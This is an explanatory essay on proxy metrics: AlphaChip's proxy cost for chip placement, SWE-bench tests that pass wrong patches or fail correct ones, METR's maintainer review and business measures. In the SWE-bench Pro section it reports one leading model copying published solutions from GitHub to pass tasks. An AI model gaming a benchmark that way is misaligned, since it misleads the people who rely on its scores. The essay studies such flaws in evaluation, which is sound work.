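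Designers must route a chip before they can reliably measure its wire length, power use, and cell area or tell whether its signals arrive on time. Engineers express timing as slack, the time left over when a signal arrives. If a signal has 1.3 nanoseconds to arrive and takes 1.5, its slack is −0.2 nanoseconds. The worst negative slack belongs to the slowest path and limits the chip's clock speed. The total negative slack is the sum of all the shortfalls and roughly indicates how much designers still have to repair.

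AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward. It places one macro at a time on a grid and gets its reward when all the macros are down. A simpler program then positions the standard cells in clusters, and the evaluator computes a proxy cost:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

The reward is the negative of this cost. To estimate wirelength, the evaluator draws the smallest rectangle around each set of pins that need connecting and adds its width to its height. For pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, which gives 7. The evaluator then adds up these figures across the chip and scales the total. Density measures how crowded the components are, and congestion measures how much wiring would need the same space, but no term measures timing or power.

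The weights of 0.5 come from *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a University of California San Diego study by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, last revised in March 2026. The default density weight in Google's code is 1, but Google engineers had advised the San Diego group to use 0.5.

### The dispute from 2021 to 2024

In June 2021 Google researchers claimed in the journal *Nature* that their method needs less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported beating RePlAce, an academic placement program, and simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s that makes small random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. Simulated annealing keeps changes that improve the layout and, early on, some that make it worse, so that it does not get stuck at the first decent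 layout.

Google did not release the five TPU blocks used for the main results in *Nature*. It released code in January 2022, but two important components came only as compiled programs that nobody outside Google could read. That year, a second group at Google wrote a paper claiming that a well-implemented version of simulated annealing beat the new method, but Google did not approve the paper for publication.

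In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues then tested the released code on public designs. A commercial program from Cadence did best, followed by simulated annealing and then Google's method. Markov combined this study with the unpublished Google paper in *The False Dawn* (2023) and concluded that Google's method was slower than the alternatives and produced worse layouts. A computing magazine published a later version as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). The *Nature* paper reported better timing on five blocks, but the proxy cost does not include timing and timing figures vary a lot from run to run, so Markov argues that the claim needed a test of statistical significance. He also alleged research misconduct, which the *Nature* authors deny.

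*Nature* added a note in September 2023 warning that the performance claims were in question. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the authors, who also released the weights of a pre-trained model. The authors quote a *Nature* editor who wrote to them that little in the paper needed correcting. Markov replies that the addendum mostly repeated earlier arguments and added one more unpublished TPU block. The addendum did not change the paper's claims or give outsiders a way to check them.

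Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean answered both critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (November 2024). Goldie and Mirhoseini had led the *Nature* paper. The three argued mainly that the San Diego group had not tested the published method, and in particular had skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip practises on other blocks before laying out the one it is given. They compared this to judging a Go program that has never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the group had used too little computing power, stopped training too early, and tested on outdated chip technologies.

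Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it, so the published data and code matter more than anyone's overall verdict. Goldie and colleagues are defending their own work. They point out that Markov co-wrote the unpublished Google paper and was a senior employee of Synopsys, which sells competing software. Kahng was the senior author of RePlAce, one of the programs in the comparison.

### What changed in the 2026 assessment

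Cheng and colleagues repeated their study with the objections in mind, and an engineering journal accepted it in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review.

| Objection to the 2023 study | What the new study did |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Started from the weights Google had released, which come from training on 20 TPU blocks, and also pre-trained models of its own |
| Too little computing power | Used 256 processes to collect training data instead of 26, with 8 GPUs as before |
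| Training stopped too early | Doubled the training from 200 to 400 rounds and repeated runs that failed |
| Outdated chip technologies | Added ASAP7, an academic 7-nanometre technology, and Google's own public 7-nanometre design |
| Possible errors in rewritten code | Computed every final proxy cost with Google's own program |

Cheng and colleagues consider all these objections fully answered. That slightly overstates their case on computing power, since the *Nature* paper used 512 processes and 16 GPUs. They rely on a 2022 paper in which Google researchers recommended a setup with 8 GPUs and reported that more processes only save time. Their results are better evidence, because a badly configured copy of AlphaChip would be unlikely to beat Google's own reference run. On Google's public design, their runs reached proxy costs of 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with Google's weights,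 both lower than the 0.787 from Google's run.

The objection about pre-training had some merit. When Cheng and colleagues enlarged Google's design to 532 macros, AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch in three attempts but succeeded with Google's weights. On the smaller Ariane processor, however, AlphaChip took about as long to reach a good layout with pre-training as without it. Goldie and colleagues had reported 6 hours with pre-training and 48 without.

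The new study compares layouts from seven sources. Three are versions of AlphaChip, one trained from scratch, one started from Google's weights, and one started from the San Diego group's own pre-training. The others are simulated annealing, RePlAce, Cadence's program CMP, and human experts from IBM Research, ETH Zurich and San Diego. The same commercial software then completed each chip, so differences in the final figures came from macro placement.

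Cheng and colleagues also strengthened the simulated annealing program from their first study. It now runs as 80 parallel copies, and nine times during a run, all the copies restart from the eight best layouts found so far. Using a quarter of the processors, the new version found layouts with proxy costs up to 26% lower than the old version's. Annealing places macros on the same grid as AlphaChip and minimises the same proxy cost, so comparing the two shows which method searches better, even if proxy cost is a poor measure of chip quality.

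On three processor designs in three technologies, annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip with Google's weights in six of nine cases, and its layouts needed less routed wire in seven. Annealing ran for less than 12 hours on one server, while AlphaChip took between 36 and 113 hours with eight GPUs and five further servers.

Some results favour AlphaChip. It reached a lower proxy cost than annealing in all three technologies on MemPool Group, the largest design, which has about 2.5 million cells. It also had better total negative slack in six of nine cases by Cheng and colleagues' count, although their results table seems to show five.

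Either count is weak evidence, because timing depends heavily on luck. Cheng and colleagues ran annealing on Ariane in ASAP7 with ten different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Total negative slack ranged from −37.3 to −141.1 nanoseconds. The main comparison happened to use the worst run, at −141.1. AlphaChip won that case with −105.0, but five of the other nine annealing runs would have beaten it.

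Cheng and colleagues did not repeat the runs that started from Google's weights, but they ran AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the same design. Its total negative slack averaged −160 nanoseconds, against −94 for annealing, and the individual runs ranged from −60 to −355. The difference between the averages is about twice its standard error, so it could be partly chance. AlphaChip's layouts also needed about 12% more wire on average than annealing's, and this difference is much clearer because the individual runs varied by only a percent or two.

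### Six layouts of one processor

The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, show how far the proxy cost can diverge from the final figures. The design uses NanGate45, an open 45-nanometre technology, with a clock period of 1.3 nanoseconds. The San Diego group did not use its own pre-trained model here, so there are six layouts to compare.

| Source of the layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Worst negative slack (ns) | Total negative slack (ns) |
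|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −0.230 | −3,012.8 |
| AlphaChip, Google's weights | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −0.230 | −1,486.5 |
| CMP | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −0.144 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −0.205 | −1,203.4 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −0.191 | −868.0 |
| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −0.097 | −321.9 |

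The annealing layout has the best proxy cost but the worst total negative slack, and the human layout is the reverse. The slowest path in the human layout takes about 1.40 nanoseconds, which would allow a clock speed of roughly 716 megahertz, compared with 1.53 nanoseconds and about 654 megahertz for the annealing layout.

Annealing's proxy cost of 0.878 is the sum of 0.054 for wirelength, 0.356 for density and 0.468 for congestion. The human layout has the same wirelength term, so its higher proxy cost comes entirely from density and congestion. These terms penalise layouts that might be hard to wire up, but the commercial software routed the human layout without breaking any design rules and used 10% less wire than it needed for annealing's layout.

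On this design, the human experts beat both versions of AlphaChip on every final measure, including cell area. Cheng and colleagues report the same for AlphaChip with Google's weights in five of the six cases on the two larger designs. Results were less one-sided on the small Ariane processor. In ASAP7, AlphaChip with Google's weights used 14% less wire than the human layout and slightly less power, but its timing slack was worse.

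Final figures do not always show which layout is better either. CMP's BlackParrot layout needs less wire and power than the human one, but the human one has better timing. Neither dominates the other, which would require being at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A company that makes battery-powered devices might prefer CMP's layout, and one that needs the highest clock speed might prefer the human one.

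### Testing a proxy by rank correlation

A proxy does not have to predict the final figures exactly. A search uses it to choose between candidates, so it mainly has to put them in the right order. Rank correlation measures how well it does so. For the version named after the statistician Maurice Kendall, one takes every possible pair of layouts and checks whether the proxy and the final measure favour the same one:

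τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs.

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means the proxy does no better than chance.

The six BlackParrot layouts form 15 pairs. Proxy cost and total negative slack rank only two of these pairs the same way (CMP against RePlAce and CMP against AlphaChip from scratch), so τ = (2 − 13)/15 = −0.73. Choosing the layout with the higher proxy cost would usually have given better timing. But BlackParrot is an extreme case. For MemPool Group in the same technology, the two measures rank seven pairs the same way and eight the opposite way, which is close to chance.

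Cheng and colleagues ran a larger test on 30 layouts that AlphaChip had produced for Ariane in ASAP7. The proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with routed wirelength, 0.32 with power, 0.09 with total negative slack and 0.05 with worst negative slack. A correlation of 0.40 means that the layout with the better proxy cost also had the better result in 70% of pairs, and 0.09 means about 55%. With 30 layouts, an unrelated score would often reach 0.13 by chance. The proxy cost is therefore of some use for predicting wirelength and power on this design, but there is no good evidence that it predicts timing.

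Goldie and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of this test, which used a single design in an old technology and left out all layouts with a proxy cost above 0.9. That cutoff excluded most of the San Diego group's own results. The new test uses a 7-nanometre technology, but still only one design, and it leaves out layouts above 1.0. A narrow range of scores tends to lower any correlation, and a proxy might separate terrible layouts from decent ones but fail to separate decent ones from good ones. But a long search spends most of its time among decent layouts, so Cheng and colleagues had a reason to test the proxy there. Including layouts with higher proxy costs would not obviously have raised the correlation, since the human layout of the same design had the highest proxy cost of all, 1.461, and the best total negative slack.

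Goldie and colleagues also argue that machine learning often works with weak proxies. Language models, for example, learn by guessing the next word, which is a very noisy signal. This argument is a good defence of a proxy that is right slightly more often than wrong, because many attempts can make up for the noise. It does not help much with timing, which might have no correlation with the proxy.

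The problem isn't limited to AlphaChip. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran six other automated placement methods through a complete design process using open-source software. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, has 20 circuits, eight of which contain macros. They scored each method relative to the software's default placer, which scores 1; lower scores are better. AutoDMP had the shortest routed wire, at 0.95, but the worst total negative slack, at 1.54. MaskPlace had by far the longest estimated wire between macros, at 1.68, but the best total negative slack, at 0.98.

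One of the circuits helps explain this. On a version of Ariane, AutoDMP cut the routed wire by 17% compared with the default placer, but its total negative slack was more than three times as large. A chip's clock speed depends on its slowest paths, so a method that minimises total wire length can shorten thousands of wires on paths that were already fast enough and still leave a few critical paths too long. Wang and colleagues add that the software had inserted fewer buffers, small amplifiers that speed up signals on long wires. That saved area and power but made the timing worse.

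A better proxy can be had later in the design process. In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) produced 200 layouts of ten circuits and compared the worst negative slack after full routing with the information available at earlier stages. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1.

| What is known about the layout | Average correlation with final worst slack | Average time per layout |
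|---|---|---|
| Estimated wirelength | −0.03 | Under 0.01 hours |
| Timing estimate before the clock network exists | 0.05 | 0.08 hours |
| Timing after the clock network | 0.38 | 0.14 hours |
| Timing after global routing, a rough plan of the wires | 0.86 | 0.20 hours |
| Timing after full routing | 1 | 3.7 hours |

Scoring 1,000 layouts after global routing would take 200 hours of computing, compared with 3,700 for full routing and less than 10 for estimated wirelength. The correlation of 0.86 may not hold for layouts made in other ways, because Chen and Han made all of theirs by changing the settings of one placement program. They also had a stake in the result, because they trained their own system on timing after global routing. Still, the correlation was at least 0.78 on each of the ten circuits, while the correlation for wirelength was negative on about half of them.

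The quick scores remain popular. A 2026 competition ranked entries by average proxy cost, and the winning team got it down to 0.9507, as naveenvenkat reports in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)*. In *See it to Place it*, Uchendu, Goel and colleagues (2026) use a model that can interpret images to suggest where macros should go, and judge the layouts mainly by estimated wirelength. Two of them had also worked on the *Nature* paper.

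### Google's own chips

Public tests cannot settle how well AlphaChip works on TPUs, because Google has not released the TPU blocks and AlphaChip may do better on designs that resemble the ones it was trained on. Markov, otherwise a scathing critic, accepts that this is possible. He reads Google's 2022 follow-up paper as showing that pre-training improves layouts when it uses earlier versions of the same design, and otherwise only saves time. A company that keeps revising one chip could therefore benefit from AlphaChip even if other methods beat it on every public design.

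Google may also be using a better version than the one Cheng and colleagues tested. Goldie and colleagues now recommend a newer program, DREAMPlace, for positioning the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the claims made in 2021. They tried it at a reviewer's suggestion, but the reviewers later advised against including the results, which are only in the project's online repository. The published assessment therefore tests the original method with newer weights.

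The strongest evidence for AlphaChip is Google's blind study from May 2020, which Goldie and colleagues describe in a footnote. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked layouts by final quality without knowing where they came from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than human experts did. The study avoids the proxy problem because the engineers judged final results. But Google has not published the layouts or the measurements, and says that its licences forbid public comparisons with commercial programs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well Google configured those programs, which matters because a commercial program did so well in San Diego.

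Google also cites its own use of the layouts as evidence. According to Goldie and colleagues, the company sent 10 AlphaChip layouts to manufacture in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the Trillium TPU, and used 7 in its Axion processor. They say that AlphaChip's share of the blocks and its lead over human experts grew with each TPU generation. Markov suspects that Google was "dogfooding", or using its own product for the sake of using it, perhaps on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions, and say that the TPU team took a long time to trust the layouts even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics.

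Their reply is plausible, and the repeated use is good evidence that the layouts met a demanding customer's standards. It is weaker evidence that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives. Engineers can try several methods on each block and keep the best result, just as a developer can keep only the faster GPU kernels. AlphaChip could then be used in every TPU even if other methods did better on most blocks. Deployment also can't show how well simulated annealing would have done with the same computing time, unless somebody tried it on the same blocks.

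The figures that could answer these questions are missing. Google reported how much computing capacity its job-scheduling formula recovered across the fleet, but it has published no comparable figure for AlphaChip's layouts in a finished TPU, or for the TPU circuit that AlphaEvolve later simplified. Communications of the ACM, the magazine that published Markov's critique, asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance and did not get them. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says that the chip company MediaTek has extended AlphaChip and improved power, performance and area. MediaTek has no obvious reason to defend a Google paper, so its use of AlphaChip is evidence against the dogfooding theory. But Google DeepMind gives no numbers there, and the improvements may come from MediaTek's changes to AlphaChip.

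Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean do not appear to have responded publicly to the 2026 revision. Their November 2024 reply addresses the 2023 study, and the new experiments have made several of their objections outdated, especially the one about pre-training. Their objection about unrepresentative designs is still partly valid. Google's public 7-nanometre design, the only Google design that outsiders can use, lacks the timing information needed to compute final figures, so Cheng and colleagues could compare only proxy costs and estimated wirelength on it.

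Researchers in this field usually compare placement programs in public contests. Independent experts test all the tools and check the results, as Madden (2026) explained in a conference talk. Such a contest could settle the question for TPUs if both sides agreed on the rules beforehand, but Google would first have to release some TPU blocks or realistic substitutes.

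## Is a software change good if it passes its tests?

A chip layout takes hours to measure properly, but most serious software projects already have a quick check. Their developers write automated tests, which run parts of the code and compare the results with the right answers. An evaluator can often run these tests on an AI-written change within minutes. Researchers have found that some changes pass although the developers would send them back, and others fail although they solve the problem. The results can therefore mislead, even though passing tests written by the project's own developers seems like a clear measure of success.

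### How SWE-bench marks a change

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for AI models built from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue". A developer then proposes a change in a "pull request", often with new tests. The maintainers, who run the project, review it and merge it into the main code if they are satisfied.

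Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

For each task, the model receives the text of the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It writes a patch, which is a list of edits. The patch counts as a success only if it passes every test that the human fix turned from failing to passing, and the tests of features that already worked. The median task has 51 tests to check that nothing else has broken, but 60% of tasks have only one test to check whether the patch fixed the problem.

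These tests only partly capture what the project wanted, because somebody wrote them to go with one particular fix. They check the cases that person thought of, sometimes using function names that person chose. The maintainers also read the code before merging it, a step SWE-bench lacks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) strictly defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A test suite can therefore err by accepting a bad change (a false pass) or rejecting a good one (a false failure).

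In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used this set as a standard measure of coding ability for about 18 months.

### Wrong patches that pass

One task in SWE-bench Verified concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user who had switched off automatic evaluation tried to create the point (1, 2) and got an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The human fix corrected the faulty check for imaginary numbers. An AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also allowed points with coordinates that really were imaginary. The patch passed because none of the tests included such a point.

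In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked for cases like this among the passing patches of three AI tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request had changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write new tests to distinguish the AI patches from the human fixes, and found different results for 29.6% of the passing patches.

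Many issues have more than one possible solution, so a patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by just over six percentage points.

False passes do more damage in an automated improvement loop than in a benchmark that allows one attempt. Suppose a model cannot solve a task, but each attempt has a 2% chance of passing because of a gap in the tests. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

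### METR's study of maintainers

Wang and colleagues judged patches by what the code did. Maintainers also care about how code is written, and in March 2026 METR (2026) published a study of which changes they would accept. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one from Sphinx, which generates documentation; and one from pytest, a testing tool. The study covered 95 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged.

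METR put the changes into private copies of the projects, restored to their state at the time of the issue, and did not tell the reviewers who had written each change. The reviewers could accept a change or request further work, as they would on GitHub. They knew the changes had passed automated tests. METR asked them to ignore whether a change included its own tests, which favoured the models because nobody had told the models to write tests.

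The maintainers reviewed the changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, and the main analysis counts every change that failed as rejected. On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the automated score.

Some of that gap reflects the reviewers' own strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

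adjusted score = share of changes accepted / 0.68.

If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. The automated scores don't change, because all the human changes pass the tests. After the adjustment, the average gap between the automated and maintainer scores was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the AI changes passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged even after the adjustment. These averages suggest the share is closer to two in five, but either figure is far above the 11% that Wang and colleagues judged to be wrong. The two studies covered different AI systems, so the difference between their results is only a rough measure of how much reviewers notice that behaviour alone does not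 reveal.

### How far to trust the adjustment

Dividing by 0.68 is exactly right only if reviewers reject good changes at a fixed rate and never accept a bad one. If they also accept some bad changes, the models' adjusted scores are too high. The adjusted scores could also be too low, because the human changes were already part of the projects, and a maintainer might have recognised some and approved them more readily. In that case, 68% would overstate how often reviewers approve good changes.

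The baseline also rests on only 47 changes. By the usual formula for a proportion, the true acceptance rate could be between about 54% and 80%, so adjusting a raw score of 34% could give anything from 42% to 63%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The unadjusted gap doesn't depend on the baseline, but using it means holding the models to a standard that a third of merged human work would fail.

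The reviewers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so their disagreements with the original decisions were mostly about finishing touches. When METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores still fell to roughly half of their automated scores, so the finding does not depend on reviewers who object to minor flaws.

A single reviewer can still have a large effect. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest project may have higher standards, or its one participating maintainer may be unusually strict. METR gave each change to only one maintainer, so the study cannot measure how often two maintainers would agree.

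### Why the maintainers said no

Reviewers rejected changes mainly because they did not properly solve the problem, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections concerned basic function. Reviewers therefore reject code that passes its tests partly because of taste and partly because of bugs that the tests missed.

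The mix of failures varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that did not solve the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would have failed the tests with earlier models failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's main improvement was in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of the Anthropic models.

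METR cautions that each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise the code after reading the reviewer's comments. The study therefore measures how many first drafts were ready to merge. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The reviewers also worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, said that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap can close quickly.

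The study also found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones. That result is much weaker, with a standard error of 5.5, and is no longer statistically significant when METR includes only the models that were the best available at their release.

### Correct patches that fail

Meanwhile the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tests were responsible, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports that they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems.

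In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific details of the original solution. One problem was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out. For example, a SymPy pull request had fixed three separate issues, but the model received the text of only one and had to pass the tests for all three.

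A test that is too strict can reject a valid solution that a model worked out itself, yet accept one it remembers from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One test in Django, a framework for building websites, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training.

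OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by a researcher had judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers, with five reviewing each task, had judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken, including tasks whose tests pass incorrect changes as well as tasks whose tests fail correct ones. The engineers named insufficient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

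The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Insufficient tests explain some of these passes, and copying explains more. Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI report that one leading model copied the published solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

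Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded 89. They published the new version, which has 642 tasks, in October 2026.

| Main fault | Tasks repaired or discarded | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grading software or its environment | 247 | Correct work can fail |
| Tests require something that the instruction does not state | 141 | Correct work can fail |
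| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Incomplete work can pass |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Correct work can fail |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

In 223 of the 480 cases, the researchers changed only grading files, often so that a script ran just the relevant tests, so the total does not mean that two-thirds of the tasks had been unusable. Most of the repaired instructions gained a short addition, such as an exact value or name that the tests already required. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task, then had to solve it from the new text.

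On the repaired version, 11 AI systems score between 87.2% and 99.4%, with Claude Opus 5 at the top. Some of the rise comes from newer models, but the tasks have also changed. They now state details the tests require, which a developer would once have had to guess or ask about. This makes an unclear criterion precise and is fairer to the models, but it also removes part of the job that METR's maintainers were judging.

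*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) instead describes a way to relax tests that demand too much, but warns that a faulty patch may pass if its error is in the part the test no longer checks. For example, one relaxed Pylint test accepts any absolute file path that contains the word "pylint".

### Why one in 27 and 59.4% can both be right

METR had assumed that SWE-bench's tests never reject good work. To check this, its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7%). That rate seems impossible to reconcile with OpenAI's 59.4%.

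OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed, and such a sample contains a disproportionate share of faulty tests. If ten of 100 tasks have tests that no ordinary correct solution can pass, a model that solves half of the other 90 fails 55 tasks, and faulty tests cause 18% of those failures. A model that solves 90% of the other 90 fails only 19 tasks, and faulty tests cause 53% of those failures. The same faulty tests therefore cause a larger share of failures as models improve.

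The two checks also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for problems whose tests could reject some correct solution. METR's maintainers reviewed particular patches, and a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad. METR also notes that its 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

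OpenAI's figures imply a rough lower limit of 16% for the share of the benchmark's 500 tasks that are faulty. This counts 82 of the 138 problems as faulty and assumes the other 362 are all fine. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Unscreened sets of tasks can be much worse. SWE-Gym is a collection of similar tasks for training coding agents, which are AI systems that edit and run code on their own. According to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), the tests in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks reject a valid alternative fix. The rejections are certain, because the researchers ran an alternative against the tests in every case. It is less certain that the alternatives were valid, because AI models judged them. Models from two different companies agreed that the alternative was valid in 963 tasks, or 43% of the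 total. An agent that trains on these tasks gets no reward for a correct solution if it differs from the original fix in a way the tests reject.

In some benchmarks, faults that let bad work pass outnumber faults that fail good work. *Veritas* (2026) includes an audit of the evaluators of several benchmarks for AI agents. In the part of the audit that covered three benchmarks, 158 suspected faults held up when checked. Of these, 91 made the evaluator too lenient and 29 made it too strict. One evaluator was supposed to check a list of genes but ignored any wrong ones, so an agent could list any number of genes without being penalized for the wrong ones.

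### Newer models and real merges

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with newer models or with rounds of revision. The closest later work is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, with a rubric for each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A change scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion it must meet before the maintainer would merge it. The other criteria affect only the size of the score.

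In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Models newer than those METR tested evidently still fall short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks. The scores do not show whether the gap between test results and reviewers' judgments has narrowed, because the tasks are different and Cognition chose them to be difficult. Cognition also keeps the tasks private and has a commercial interest in the subject. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info".

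SlopCodeBench, whose results Snorkel AI publishes, more closely resembles ongoing work on a project. Agents extend the same program over a series of checkpoints, 196 in all, while the benchmark tracks how bloated the code becomes. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting solves 69% of the checkpoints by the "core" count but 16% by the strict one. However, the agents respond to new tasks rather than to a reviewer's comments.

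Records of real pull requests look more favourable. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) studied a sample of agents' pull requests that reorganised code without changing what it does, and found that developers had merged 73.5% of them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found acceptance rates from 30% for Devin to 73% for Codex, Claude Code and Jules across 1,105 attempts by agents to make software faster.

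These rates are poor evidence that independent reviewers approved. Among merged changes, the person who had set the agent to work also did the merging in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. Many of the merged reorganisations introduced new Pylint warnings. A merge is itself a proxy for quality, and how reliable it is depends on who decides and how carefully.

### What tests can certify

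When a change passes a test suite, the program has given the expected results for the tested inputs on the machine that ran them. Reviewers cannot reliably establish this by reading the code, and to know whether a change makes a program faster, they have to time it. *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran performance fixes that maintainers had rejected, usually quickly and without giving a reason, and found that most of the claimed improvements did not hold up.

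Tests can also cover more of the review than they do in SWE-bench. Lu and colleagues run the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where the tests should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the bug. Their evaluator also limits which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. If a valid solution uses a different function name, a language model adapts the tests to it, but someone then has to check the model's judgement.

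Other requirements concern what will happen when somebody edits the code later. One FrontierCode task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that a program should use to print all its warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently printed the first line through the function and sent the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line will go there and the rest will stay on the screen. No test of the program's present output can detect this problem. A search of the code could, but only after someone had decided that it mattered. The FrontierCode rubric treats the problem as a blocker, but a maintainer who never expected to redirect the warnings might have merged the change.

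## How can a gain in business software be measured?

A change can pass its tests and satisfy the maintainers without helping the business that runs the software. A shop may install a well-written checkout page and sell no more than before. Researchers have therefore looked for the effects of AI at several points between the code and the firm's profits, and the gains they report are usually smaller at the points closer to profits.

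### The parts that already have a number

When Google put AlphaEvolve on sale, it published results from some customers. InfoQ reports that Klarna, a payments company, searched roughly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed of its machine-learning models. FM Logistic shortened the routes its warehouse workers take to collect goods by 10.4%. Kinaxis, which sells supply-chain software, made its forecasts 22% more accurate and cut their running time by 90%.

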